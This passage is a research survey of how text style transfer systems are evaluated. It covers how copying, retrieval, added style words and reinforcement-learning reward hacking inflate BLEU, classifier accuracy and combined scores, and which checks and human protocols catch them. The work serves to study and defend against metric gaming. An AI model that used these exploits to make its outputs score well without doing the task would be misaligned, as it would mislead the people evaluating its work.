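A constructed example shows why. One of the paper's expert sentences is "Prostate cancer usually progresses slowly and rarely causes symptoms until advanced." Put "Doctors say" in front. The output has 13 words, 11 of which come from the input in their original order, so

source BLEU = (11/13 × 10/12 × 9/11 × 8/10)^(1/4) ≈ 0.82

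or 82 on the usual scale. The sentence is grammatical, and a classifier that has learned to associate "doctors" with the patient version will probably accept it. If its embedding similarity to the input is 0.95, then

ACC × SIM × FL = 1 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.95

The human version reads "Prostate cancer usually causes no symptoms until it reaches an advanced stage." It shares no four-word sequence with the input, so its source BLEU is 0. Its embedding similarity to the input is probably lower too, because it doesn't mention that the cancer grows slowly. The cheat would therefore score higher than the human version on a J that measures similarity to the input, although it wouldn't help a patient who didn't understand the original.

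Comparing J with the product of the averages exposes the mixture baseline, but it would not detect a system that did this to every sentence, because the same sentences would pass all the measures. A similarity cut-off would not detect it either, since near-copies are as similar to the input as outputs can be.

Cao and colleagues considered SARI, a score from text simplification, more promising. It checks which words a system added, deleted and kept against both the input and the human rewrites, so a system loses credit for keeping words it should have removed. On the task of writing for patients, the original ControlledGen scored 0.217 and the best system scored 0.354. They report no SARI for the version that added "doctors". SARI also misses some errors, since a system that turned a passage on collapsed lungs into "ear skin disease in the lungs and the lungs may occur in other disorders"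 scored 0.338.

Another approach is to fix the classifier. Pang points out that "Oliver" is a strong sign of Dickens only because of *Oliver Twist*, and suggests masking content words that are typical of one collection before training the classifier. That should work for "doctors" but would do little about "eg", which is a real feature of professional medical writing. It's simpler to count how many outputs contain the entire input in its original order. A few correct rewrites will do this, but if most outputs do, someone should read them before trusting the scores.

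### Retrieving sentences and swapping words

Li and colleagues also tested two simple systems without a neural generator. They meant them as honest baselines, but the results are just as informative about the metrics. Both begin by deleting the phrases that mark the original sentiment. A phrase u counts as a marker of style v if its salience is above a threshold:

s(u, v) = (count of u in style v + λ) / (count of u in the other style + λ)

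On Yelp, λ was 1 and the threshold was 15. A phrase that occurs 100 times in negative reviews and 4 times in positive ones has a salience of 101/5, or 20.2, so the system deletes it.

Next, both systems look for a sentence in the target style whose remaining words are similar to the input's. The retrieve-only baseline returns that sentence word for word. The template baseline keeps the input and fills the gaps with the retrieved sentence's sentiment phrases. For the complaint "we sit down and we got some really slow and lazy service," the retrieve-only baseline returned "i got a veggie hoagie that was massive and some grade a customer service." The template baseline kept the opening and continued with "the service is always great and even better service."

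Crowd workers rated 400 outputs per system for grammar, content and sentiment, and an output counted as a success if it got at least 4 out of 5 on each. The table compares these success rates on Yelp with the automatic scores. The paper doesn't combine accuracy and BLEU, so the geometric mean is this report's addition.

| System | Accuracy (%) | Reference BLEU | Geometric mean | Human success (%) |
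|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 81.7 | 11.8 | 31.0 | 21 |
| Delete and retrieve | 88.7 | 8.4 | 27.3 | 29 |
| Delete only | 85.7 | 7.5 | 25.4 | 24 |
| Multi-decoder | 47.6 | 7.1 | 18.4 | 8 |
| Cross-aligned autoencoder | 73.7 | 3.1 | 15.1 | 14 |
| Style embedding | 8.7 | 11.8 | 10.1 | 9 |
| Retrieve only | 95.4 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 25 |

The automatic scores of the two baselines are misleading in opposite directions. The template system ranks first on the geometric mean but fourth in human evaluation. Its outputs keep the right words but are often ungrammatical, and neither automatic score measures grammar. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of an automatic fluency score favours the template system.

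Retrieval has the highest accuracy and would be the best system here by that measure alone. Pang notes that the first papers in the field reported no other automatic score. Adding BLEU drops retrieval to last place, but human raters put it second, ahead of all three earlier neural systems. Yelp reviews are short and repetitive, so the training data sometimes contains a good answer in different words, which BLEU scores poorly. Raters still marked retrieval down for content, its usual weakness. Its average of 2.7 out of 5 was the lowest of the seven systems, and three quarters of its outputs failed.

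BLEU scores vary too much between papers for fine comparisons. Li and colleagues report 11.8 for the template system and 8.4 for delete-and-retrieve. Pang's table, which uses another group's calculations for the same test sentences, lists 18.0 and 12.6.

Swapping or deleting words works better when only a few words convey the style, as is often the case in toxic comments. *Learning from Response not Preference* (2024) reports results for the same baselines on detoxification, where accuracy is called STA.

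| System | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| Template | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Retrieve only | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.31 |

The paper attributes the high STA of the last two systems to their first step, which deletes the toxic words. For both, J is almost exactly the product of the three averages, so they aren't passing different measures on different sentences. Part of the template system's J of 0.51 is probably deserved, because removing an insult can be most of the work of detoxifying a sentence. The 0.31 for retrieval is harder to defend, because retrieved sentences usually say something else, and their similarity of 0.36 still counts toward J. *DiffuDetox* (2023), which takes its baseline results from the ParaDetox work, adds a reference BLEU of 53.9 for the template system and only 4.7 for retrieval.

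Retrieval looks even better in *Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language* (2021), where it had the highest geometric mean of the baselines. It also beat systems based on condBERT, a language model that replaces toxic words, because its human-written sentences were more fluent. But models fine-tuned on 200 examples outperformed it.

Simple tricks score much lower on formality. When Krishna and colleagues scored the two 2018 baselines on GYAFC, only 37.1% of the template outputs passed as formal and only 32.3% passed the fluency check, for a J of 7.8 out of 100. Retrieval had an accuracy of 90.0, a similarity of 9.0 and a J of 5.5. A trick that gets half the maximum score on toxicity can therefore be nearly useless on another style, and a method that does well on one dataset may simply suit the words that mark the style in that dataset.

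### Which check stops which trick

The mixture baseline and the duplicate replacement exploit averaging across sentences, while the other strategies exploit the scores of individual sentences, sometimes on one measure and sometimes on all three.

| Strategy | What it exploits | Effect on J | Check that stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of copies and random sentences | Averaging | J stays low | Combining the scores per sentence |
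| Duplicates in place of failures | Averaging | J rises a little | Minimum similarity, count of repeated outputs |
| Copying every input | Single sentence: word overlap | J stays near 0 | Style classifier, scores for a plain copy |
| Retrieval from the target style | Single sentence: style and fluency | Partial credit | Minimum similarity, search for the output in the training data |
| Template with swapped words | Single sentence: style and overlap | Varies with the style | Fluency check for each sentence |
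| Added style words | Single sentence: all three | J can be high | Count of outputs that contain the whole input, human reading |

Combining scores per sentence fully stops only the first of the averaging tricks, and it doesn't address added style words. Most of the additional checks take a few lines of code. The fluency check for the template system is the least certain entry, because a better language model could smooth the joins and produce a fluent sentence that is still a poor transfer.

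*Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* asks a language model to imitate the style of an example text, and compares the results with two naive systems, one that returns the input and one that returns the example. Returning the example would score very well on a metric that only measures closeness to the example's style. The paper therefore also uses the overlap score ROUGE to measure how many words and phrases each output shares with the example, which penalises systems that copy its content. No system can beat an exact copy of the input on a metric that compares meaning with the input, or beat the example itself on closeness to the example's style. A new method should therefore be judged by whether it comes reasonably close to both baselines' best scores on the same sentences.

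## Trained systems that satisfy the classifier and lose the input

Most degenerate outputs come from ordinary training, without anyone trying to cheat. A model that learns without paired sentences never sees a correct answer, so researchers train it on substitute signals, which often resemble the scores they later use to grade it. If a bad sentence scores better on these signals than a good rewrite, training makes the bad sentence more likely.

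Training commonly uses two kinds of signal. A style signal, usually from a classifier, is high when the output looks like the target style. It ignores the input, so any typical sentence in the target style scores well if this signal is used alone. A reconstruction signal is high when a model can recover the input from the output. Used alone, it favours copying, because an input is easiest to recover from an exact copy. Luo and colleagues give an example of what can happen when the signal for preserving content is too weak: a system asked to make "The food is delicious" negative may output "The movie is bad."

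A classifier that stays fixed during training gives the system another shortcut. The classifier has learned to separate two sets of human sentences, and a few cue words are often enough for that. The medical system learned to add one such word, "doctors", to its inputs, and it needed to learn almost nothing else about writing for patients to satisfy the classifier.

### Turning up the sentiment

Xu, Cheung and Cao (2020), in *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision*, measured the trade-off by changing the strength of the style edit while keeping the trained model the same. Their model was a β-VAE, a type of variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns a sentence into a list of numbers, called the latent code, and its decoder tries to rebuild the sentence from the code. Training maximises

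E[log p(x|z)] − β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where x is the sentence, z is its code, q is the encoder's distribution over codes and p(z) is a fixed bell-shaped distribution. The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds the sentence accurately. The second keeps the codes from straying too far from p(z), with a strength of β.

The β-VAE learned from Yelp reviews without sentiment labels, but one of the 80 numbers in its latent code predicted sentiment on its own with about 75% accuracy, while the others did no better than chance. Xu and colleagues changed only that number, moving it by one standard deviation, by two, or to the most extreme value in the training data, and decoded the result. They repeated this with a second β-VAE whose encoder had received more intensive training.

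| Model | Size of the change | Accuracy (%) | Source BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | One standard deviation | 51.0 | 4.0 |
| β-VAE | Two standard deviations | 78.4 | 1.5 |
| β-VAE | Extreme value | 98.2 | 0.6 |
| β-VAE, better-trained encoder | One standard deviation | 26.8 | 27.9 |
| β-VAE, better-trained encoder | Two standard deviations | 57.5 | 11.7 |
| β-VAE, better-trained encoder | Extreme value | 88.1 | 4.6 |

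In both models, every increase in accuracy came with a loss of content, although the second model's accuracies are noisy, with standard deviations of about 15 points for the two larger changes. Good rewrites also lower source BLEU, but the human rewrites in the same paper still score 25.3, so a score of 0.6 means that almost none of the input remains.

One input was "the pizza is offered without toppings and it's lacking in flavor." After the smallest change, the second model's output was still a complaint, now about a lack of "pittsburgh sauce". After the largest, its output was "the service is a great cut and the food is top notch in charlotte." That sentence would presumably satisfy the classifier, but it no longer mentions the pizza.

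This model was trained without a classifier, so it can't have learned to exploit one. Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to the decoder having been trained only on codes that the encoder produced from real sentences. A large change to one number in a code can move it into a region with no training codes, where the decoder's output may not reflect the content. To check this, they estimated the probability of codes before and after the change, and found that larger changes produced less probable codes. A second analysis found that the codes for text formed many separate clusters, while those for images formed one connected region. This would explain why the same kind of edit works better on images.

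Their remedy, CP-VAE, confines part of the code to a bounded region whose corners stand for factors such as positive and negative sentiment. One extra training term keeps the corners apart, and another spreads the training sentences across the region so that it has no holes. The model had an accuracy of 60.2% and a source BLEU of 33.7, a much better combination than any row in the table. Without the term that fills the holes, the model kept more of the input but mostly left its sentiment unchanged, as accuracy fell to 12.3% and source BLEU rose to 49.3.

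Xu and colleagues also report an even more extreme result for an earlier system on Amazon product reviews. The cross-aligned autoencoder had an accuracy of 75.5%, a perplexity of 39.3 and a source BLEU of 0.0, compared with 41.2%, 68.6 and 45.7 for the human rewrites. It scored much better than the human rewrites on style and fluency, although its outputs shared almost no word sequences with its inputs. The Amazon classifier was right on only 84% of real reviews, which may explain part of the low human accuracy, but a better classifier wouldn't have detected the missing content.

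### Shakespeare and tweets

One could argue about how much of the meaning lost in sentiment transfer is a failure, but turning Shakespeare into tweets should preserve the meaning. Krishna and colleagues trained UNMT, DLSM and their own STRAP on equal numbers of Shakespeare lines and English tweets, and tested them in both directions. The data came from their own collection of 11 styles, which also includes the Bible, song lyrics and James Joyce.

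An output passed only if the classifier picked the target style from all 11, so being unlike the source wasn't enough. The classifier correctly identified the style of 88.9% of real sentences. SIM here measures similarity to the input. The last column is calculated from the published averages.

| System | ACC | SIM | FL | J | Product of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy baseline | 0.1 | 100.0 | 69.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
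| UNMT | 76.7 | 20.6 | 37.7 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| DLSM | 64.2 | 19.6 | 33.1 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| STRAP, most likely words | 20.3 | 65.0 | 81.1 | 8.7 | 10.7 |
| STRAP, varied words | 43.2 | 54.5 | 68.3 | 13.9 | 16.1 |

UNMT has by far the highest accuracy, but its J is about a third that of the best version of STRAP. Krishna and colleagues read the outputs and found that UNMT and DLSM often produced arbitrary features of the target style and ignored the input's meaning. Having to choose among 11 styles makes the style test harder, but it did not prevent this because the classifier is not given the input.

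For DLSM, the product of the averages is more than twice J, so the outputs that pass the style test tend to fail on meaning or grammar. On formality, the two figures are nearly equal. When the styles are further apart, DLSM, which was not designed as a mixture, starts to resemble the mixture baseline.

STRAP also loses similarity and gains accuracy when it is allowed to sample less likely words. The trade is worthwhile here, since J rises from 8.7 to 13.9, but on formality the same change lowers J from 45.5 to 38.3. No setting works for every pair of styles, and one chosen for its accuracy could easily be a bad one.

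### Models that drift towards copying

Other trained systems fail by changing too little. Krishna and colleagues ran a system by Sudhakar, Upadhyay and Maheswaran that deletes style words and uses a pretrained language model to generate the new sentence. On GYAFC it had an accuracy of 41.7, a similarity of 67.8 and a J of 18.1, and its outputs were nearly word-for-word copies of the input. UNMT and DLSM have a similar J on this dataset, but with high accuracy and much lower similarity. All three systems are poor, as their low J scores indicate, but a developer would need the separate scores to know what to fix.

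On Shakespeare, Krishna and colleagues could get fluent text from Dai and colleagues' Transformer system only when it copied the input word by word. They also had trouble with the system's code, which lacked a stopping rule and was built around Yelp, so this result is weak evidence about the method itself.

Their experiments with STRAP are better evidence because they change one component at a time. STRAP first paraphrases the input into plainer wording, then a second model, trained for the target style, rewrites the paraphrase. To make the paraphraser change more than a word or two, Krishna and colleagues filtered about 50 million sentence pairs down to 75,000, removing pairs that shared too many words or kept them in a similar order.

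| Version of STRAP | GYAFC ACC | GYAFC SIM | GYAFC J | Shakespeare ACC | Shakespeare SIM | Shakespeare J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 67.7 | 72.5 | 45.5 | 71.7 | 56.4 | 34.7 |
| Less diverse paraphraser | 61.2 | 79.5 | 43.8 | 49.7 | 64.4 | 28.2 |
| No paraphrase of the test input | 27.5 | 78.5 | 20.7 | 40.1 | 66.1 | 23.3 |
| No pretrained language model | 84.6 | 43.8 | 23.1 | 75.6 | 26.7 | 13.6 |

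Without the diversity filters, the paraphraser copied more of its input. Similarity rose and accuracy fell. J also fell, though only slightly on formality. Skipping the paraphrase had a larger effect. The second model had learned to add style to plain text, and when it received the original sentence instead, it usually left the style unchanged.

Replacing the pretrained language model with a smaller network trained from scratch produced the highest accuracy in the table on both datasets, but similarity fell to 43.8 and 26.7. Choosing a system by accuracy alone would therefore favor the network without pretraining. Krishna and colleagues suspect that 75,000 pairs were too few for the network to learn paraphrasing. It could still learn what the target style looks like, which is easier.

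### Reward formulas in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a scoring function gives each a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scoring function can be almost anything, including measures that ordinary training can't use because they have no usable gradient. This lets researchers train directly on the qualities they want to measure. But the model produces thousands of outputs during training, and any that score well because of a flaw in the measures also become more likely.

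Gong, Bhat and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus*, used a weighted sum:

reward = 1.0 × style + 0.5 × content + 0.5 × fluency

The style score is the classifier's probability that the output is in the target style. The content score is the negative of the word mover's distance between input and output, divided by the length. This distance measures how far the words of one sentence must move in embedding space to become the words of the other. The fluency score is the average log probability of the words under a language model. Gong and colleagues set the weights of the three scores by rule of thumb.

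When a reward adds its component scores, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. An exact copy of the input has the maximum content score, 0, and a style score near 0, while an unrelated sentence in the target style has a style score near 1. If both are equally fluent, the unrelated sentence gets the higher reward unless its content score is below −2, which for ten-word sentences requires a word mover's distance of more than 20.

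Gong and colleagues knew about both extremes, and their system was far from either, with average human ratings for content between 4.96 and 5.33 out of 6. But one of its sample outputs, for a complaint about fries and burgers, is "Love you fries, burgers, always fun burger, authentic!", which has positive words and the right food but is hardly a sentence.

The trouble they ran into was with the classifier. They had trained it once on human text and then trained the generator to raise its score, but the outputs still weren't in the target style. The generator had apparently found text that pleased the classifier without matching the style. They therefore kept retraining the classifier on a mix of human sentences and fresh outputs, using the loss

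L = −(1/K) × [ Σ log D(human sentence) + Σ log(1 − D(generated sentence)) ]

where D is the probability that the classifier assigns to the target style and K is the number of sentences of each kind. This loss is low when human sentences get high probabilities and generated ones get low probabilities. If the generator discovers that a certain word always works, the classifier soon learns to distrust that word.

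But retraining the classifier has two drawbacks. The loss treats every generated sentence as a bad example, including the good ones, so the classifier would do no better than chance against a perfect generator. Retraining also does nothing to preserve the input's meaning, because the classifier receives only the output. It does work well against simple tricks that a fixed classifier would keep rewarding.

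Gong and colleagues trained a separate style classifier for the final evaluation. It classified at least 98% of the sentiment outputs as having the target style, but only 60.1% of the outputs meant to be formal. Human judges rated the output as more formal than the informal input in 83% of cases, but this comparison is an easier test. The fluency model was less independent than the style classifier. It was a two-layer recurrent language model trained on target-style text, much like the one used for the reward.

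### Harmonic means and awkward sentences

Luo and colleagues trained two models together, one for each direction of the transfer. The style reward, Rₛ, is the probability that a fixed classifier assigns to the target style. The content reward, R꜀, is the probability that the backward model recovers the input from the output. They combine the two for each sentence with a weighted harmonic mean:

R = (1 + β²) × R꜀ × Rₛ / (β² × R꜀ + Rₛ)

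With their β of 0.5 (unrelated to the VAE's β), content counts four times as much as style. The table below uses invented values to compare this formula with an ordinary average that has the same weights.

| Output | R꜀ | Rₛ | Weighted average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the input | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Unrelated target-style sentence | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Reasonable rewrite | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

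Training on the ordinary average would lead the model to copy its input. Under the harmonic mean, the rewrite scores far higher than the other two outputs. Luo and colleagues also compute the harmonic mean for each sentence, which rules out the mixture trick.

But neither reward measures whether the output reads well. Luo and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on its own led to what they call "tricky sentences". In their example, the model may turn a complaint about "really slow and lazy service" into "We sit down and got some really great and great service." Only two of the 11 words have changed, which gives a source BLEU of about 61. The new words are strongly positive, and the backward model can easily predict where they go. The sentence would therefore score well on both rewards even though it reads unnaturally.

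To prevent this, they alternated reinforcement learning with ordinary training on artificial pairs. The backward model turns a real positive review into a negative one, and the forward model learns to recover the original. The forward model's target is always a sentence written by a person, which keeps its language natural. Training on these pairs becomes less frequent over time. Human raters scored the Yelp outputs from 1 to 5, and an output again counted as successful if it scored at least 4 on all three qualities.

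| Training | Style | Content | Fluency | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.29 | 4.08 | 3.73 | 43% |
| Artificial pairs only | 3.45 | 4.19 | 4.31 | 41% |
| Both | 4.11 | 4.33 | 4.31 | 54% |

Reinforcement learning alone gave the best style and the worst fluency. Ranking by accuracy alone would have put it above the full system, even though the full system produced successful rewrites much more often. The human ratings are especially useful here because the automatic style grader used the same type of network as the reward, and Luo and colleagues don't say whether it was the same trained copy.

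### Language models trained on style rewards

Newer work applies the same idea to large language models. These models start out fluent, so they are less likely to produce phrases like "great and great service", but the rewards still miss some errors.

Gu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity*, trained a model to hit a particular degree of a style, such as a four-star review or a high-school reading level. They first trained it on rewrites by GPT-4o-mini that a style classifier or formula had approved. Then they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that limits how much the model can change in one step. The reward was

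R = 0.5 × sentence style + 0.3 × vocabulary + 0.2 × consistency

The vocabulary part is high when the output's mix of words resembles that of the target level, so it rewards words typical of that level. The consistency part is the precision half of BERTScore, so it penalizes additions but not omissions. An output that drops half of the input and copies the rest word for word still scores almost perfectly on consistency.

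For reading level, the sentence part depends on the Flesch Reading Ease formula:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Higher Flesch Reading Ease scores mean easier text. A 20-word sentence with 30 syllables scores 59.6, and splitting it in half with a full stop raises the score to 69.8 without changing the words. The middle-school and high-school targets are 70 and 50, so adding one full stop can close half of that gap. The vocabulary reward reduces the incentive to do this because full stops don't affect it.

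Gu and colleagues' primary metric averages the sentence and vocabulary rewards, so they grade style mainly with the scores used to train the model. On reading level, the best version of PPO raised this metric from 0.34 to 0.38, while overlap with the input, measured by ROUGE-L, fell from 60.5 to 57.0. They attribute the fall to how ROUGE-L works, which is plausible because replacing words with harder or easier ones has to reduce overlap. On Yelp, overlap rose from 45.2 to 47.8, so there is no sign that the model simply ignored its inputs.

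The paper's sample outputs lose some of the original meaning. A restaurant review recommends ordering a pitcher of beer, but the college-level version says it is "imperative to reserve a pitcher of lager". The main text doesn't discuss reward hacking, the usual name for exploiting a reward in this way. A grader outside the training loop would have been useful.

In *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025) trained models to write new stories in the style of Jane Austen, Mark Twain and two others. The models write new text rather than rewriting an input, but the style reward raises the same problem. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) generates several outputs for each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward was 60% style, 30% story quality and 10% completeness. Giving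 high style scores to texts by different authors could invite reward hacking, and Liu and colleagues chose their style judge partly because it rarely made this mistake.

The same judge then graded the results. The Austen model averaged 0.984, compared with 0.521 for the much larger GPT-oss-120B. Only the top quarter of genuine same-author pairs reach a score of 1, so the model's stories match Austen more consistently than an author's own books usually match each other. The model may have learned to produce what the judge scores highly. A more innocent explanation is that the genuine pairs came from different books, while each Austen story was compared with the one book the model had learned to imitate. An independent judge could have helped to tell these explanations apart. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training on only 50 plots can encourage repeated high-reward structures, such as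 similar openings.

The completeness reward is a simple but sensible protection because it is zero for any story under 500 words or without the required closing line. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) shows what can happen without a length requirement. It used reinforcement learning to train a model to write scientific abstracts matching a list of properties, such as the research area and the organism. One output was a single short sentence that scored 8 out of 8. The grader counted its mention of fruit flies as evidence for both the organism and the sample size. Each criterion was checked separately, and none tested whether the text was a proper abstract. Multiplying the criterion scores for each output wouldn't have helped, because this one passed them all.

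### Hard limits and independent graders

A harmonic mean lowers the reward gradually as one part gets worse. A hard gate cuts it off. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability*, use one for synthetic speech, where the style reward measures how well a voice suits the character. A speech recogniser transcribes the output, and its error rate E determines the reward:

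R = 0 if E > τ, and otherwise R = style − λ × E

Here τ is the highest tolerated error rate and λ sets the penalty for smaller errors. The gate is meant to stop the model from learning "expressive gibberish". An equivalent gate for text would give no reward to outputs below a minimum similarity to the input. As in grading, this would rule out unrelated sentences in the target style but not copies of the input with a few style words added.

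*AuthorMix* (Thillainathan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) deals with the grading problem most directly. Its system rewrites text in an author's style from only 16 examples. It combines small add-on networks, each trained on a different author, and uses GRPO to learn only how strongly to apply each one at each layer of the language model. Training these few hundred numbers at most probably leaves less room for strange solutions than retraining billions of weights. The reward for each rewrite is the geometric mean of a style score and a meaning score.

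AuthorMix was graded first with the two scoring models that had supplied its training reward, then with a style model and a similarity model that had played no part in training. It had the highest combined score under the original models, and the second grading supported that result. If AuthorMix had only learned the quirks of the first pair, its advantage should have shrunk or disappeared under the second. Human raters also placed it first or equal first on every quality they judged.

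A new grader can still fail on the same outputs as the old one. In one of Thillainathan and colleagues' examples, the output of TinyStyler, an earlier system, begins "I wanted to tell you all" and then repeats "and tell you all" four times. Its meaning score is 0.800, higher than the 0.768 for a readable version by GPT-5.1. A different similarity model could easily score it too high as well, because the loop contains little except words from the input. Counting repeated phrases would detect the loop.

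The table compares the protections and the graders in the reinforcement learning studies.

| Study | Protection during training | Who or what graded style |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Classifier retrained on outputs | Separate classifier, people |
| Luo and colleagues | Harmonic mean, artificial pairs | Same type of classifier as the reward, people |
| Liu and colleagues | Judge with few false matches, length rule | Judge that supplied the reward |
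| Gu and colleagues | Consistency reward | Mainly the style rewards themselves |
| Ren and colleagues | Hard gate on errors | Score that supplied the reward, people |
| Thillainathan and colleagues | Geometric mean, few trainable numbers | Reward models, held-out models, people |

Grading with the reward model can show that training optimised the reward, but not that the style improved. The same limit applies to systems that generate several candidates and submit the one the scoring model rates highest, as some competition entrants do. Researchers who have a held-out grader could run it at regular intervals during training. If the reward keeps rising while the held-out score levels off or falls, the model is probably learning to score well with the reward model rather than to transfer the style, and it would make sense to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

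## What human judges see that the scores miss

A held-out scoring model may miss the same failures as the model it replaces, so researchers also collect human ratings. Raters can only object to problems that the questions cover, though many researchers treat their ratings as the definitive measure of quality. If raters are asked the wrong questions, they too can give high ratings to a copied input or an unrelated sentence.

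### Three ways of asking

In the most common format, raters score each output separately for style, content and fluency, usually from 1 to 5. An exact copy of the input should get a 5 for content and a 1 for style, while an unrelated sentence in the target style should get the opposite. Both failures are visible in the ratings of individual sentences, but averaging each criterion over all outputs hides them, as it does with automatic scores. Li and colleagues' rule prevents this by counting an output only if it gets at least 4 on every criterion.

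In a side-by-side choice, the rater sees two texts and picks the better one, so one system wins even if both produce nonsense. Raters who see an example of the target style and two candidates, but not the input, can't tell when a candidate has changed the subject. Some studies ask only which output is better overall. Krishna and colleagues object that this requires raters to understand both the styles and the task, and that a single overall score is more biased than a combination of independent ones.

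With a paraphrase scale, raters judge whether the output means the same as the input and whether it is grammatical. Unrelated text scores low, but a copy of the input gets full marks, and so does a copy with a few style words added, if it reads well. Style therefore needs a separate test.

### The 2020 study of UNMT, DLSM and STRAP

Krishna and colleagues used a three-point paraphrase scale to compare their system, STRAP, with UNMT and DLSM. For each model, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged 150 pairs of inputs and outputs. Three workers labelled each pair:

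- 0 if the output was not a paraphrase of the input
- 1 if it was an ungrammatical paraphrase
- 2 if it was a grammatical paraphrase

The researchers used the label that at least two workers chose, and collected more labels if all three disagreed. The style classifier still decided whether the output was in the target style. An output counted as a joint success if it passed the classifier and had a label of 2. The table gives percentages, with the automatic J for comparison.

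| Dataset and system | Target style (classifier) | Paraphrase (people) | Both | Joint success | Automatic J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality: UNMT | 77.3 | 22.7 | 14.7 | 7.3 | 20.0 |
| Formality: DLSM | 78.0 | 24.0 | 15.3 | 10.0 | 18.6 |
| Formality: STRAP, most likely words | 71.3 | 76.0 | 54.7 | 41.3 | 45.5 |
| Formality: STRAP, varied words | 79.3 | 56.7 | 46.0 | 28.0 | 38.3 |
| Shakespeare: UNMT | 69.3 | 20.7 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 14.6 |
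| Shakespeare: DLSM | 65.3 | 37.3 | 21.3 | 9.3 | 16.3 |
| Shakespeare: STRAP, most likely words | 70.7 | 79.3 | 56.0 | 47.3 | 34.7 |
| Shakespeare: STRAP, varied words | 74.7 | 54.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 | 27.5 |

On formality, only 34 of UNMT's 150 outputs were paraphrases, and 11 were joint successes. STRAP had 114 paraphrases and 62 joint successes, also out of 150. The sampling error on the joint success rate is about 8 percentage points either way for STRAP and 4 for UNMT, so chance can't explain the difference. The classifier alone would have ranked both older systems above STRAP's main version.

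Automatic J also ranks STRAP first, but by a smaller margin than the human judgments do. On formality, STRAP's J is 2.4 times DLSM's, while its human-judged rate of joint success is 4.1 times DLSM's. J gives partial credit for similarity, while an output that workers label 0 gets none, which probably explains much of the difference. Varied word choice also lowered STRAP's joint success on formality by 13 points, but its automatic J by only 7.

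Krishna and colleagues relied on the classifier to judge style because they thought untrained workers would find unfamiliar styles hard to rate. That is reasonable for Shakespeare but less so for formality, which other researchers have asked people to rate. It also means a system could do well by adding style words. If "Furthermore, moreover, gotta see both sides of the story" fooled the classifier, workers might well accept it as a grammatical paraphrase, and it would count as a joint success. There is no sign that STRAP worked this way, but the protocol couldn't have detected it.

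Workers also did not judge exact copies. The researchers gave these a label of 2 automatically and relied on the classifier to reject them. The classifier accepts 5.2% of copied inputs on formality and 9.6% on Shakespeare, so a system that copied everything would have roughly those joint success rates. UNMT and DLSM scored 7.3% and 9.3% on Shakespeare, no better by this measure than returning the input. Including the copy baseline in the human study would have made this obvious. The mixture baseline would have done worse than copying on formality, at about 2%, because only 40% of its outputs are copies and workers would reject nearly all the rest.

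The test for copies also ignored capitals and punctuation, so on formality, an output that only added a capital letter and a full stop would get the top label without anyone reading it, even if the input was ungrammatical. The scale doesn't record whether outputs labelled 0 were fluent, so a well-written sentence on another subject gets the same label as gibberish.

Agreement between workers was slight to moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.13 and 0.45. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

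κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected if workers had answered at random with the same overall frequencies. A kappa of 0.13 means that their agreement was only 13% of the way from chance to perfect. But workers agreed more on outputs that clearly weren't paraphrases, such as those of UNMT and DLSM on formality, so the low figures for these two systems are fairly reliable. STRAP's 79.3% on Shakespeare is less certain, because workers found the older English harder to judge.

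### Asking whether a rewrite is easier to understand

People can judge style without knowing its conventions if the question is about its purpose. Xu, Saxon and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Knowledge Assimilation for Expert-Layman Text Style Transfer*, tried this on the medical texts that Cao and colleagues had collected. They sampled 500 test sentences and asked Turk workers three questions about each output:

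1. Is it about the same thing as the input?
2. Is its medical vocabulary easier or harder to understand?
3. How good is its grammar?

Workers could point at a medical term to see its definition. The instructions suggested that they count the definitions they needed for each sentence. When the target was professional language, harder vocabulary counted as better.

A rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 was a success, and overall success required all three on the same output.

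| System | Content (%) | Understanding (%) | Grammar (%) | All three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlledGen | 85.2 | 19.5 | 73.9 | 8.6 |
| Delete and retrieve | 69.5 | 32.1 | 47.2 | 12.3 |
| Best new model | 86.0 | 37.3 | 66.6 | 21.6 |

ControlledGen, the system that mostly copied its inputs, did very well on content and had the best grammar, so averaging the three success rates would put it ahead of delete-and-retrieve, at 59.5% against 49.6%. Counting only outputs that succeed on all three measures reverses the order. If success on each measure were independent, 12.3% of ControlledGen's outputs would succeed on all three, but only 8.6% did, which suggests that the outputs that succeeded on vocabulary often failed on content or grammar.

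The table leaves out another earlier system, Style Transformer, because its published results are inconsistent. Its success rate is 11.3% on all three questions but 5.8% on understanding and grammar alone, which is impossible because any output that passes all three questions also passes those two.

The vocabulary question also guards well against added style words. Xu, Saxon and colleagues found, as Cao and colleagues had, that randomly adding words such as "patient" could fool the style classifier. A worker has little reason to give a higher rating for such a word if the difficult terms are still there.

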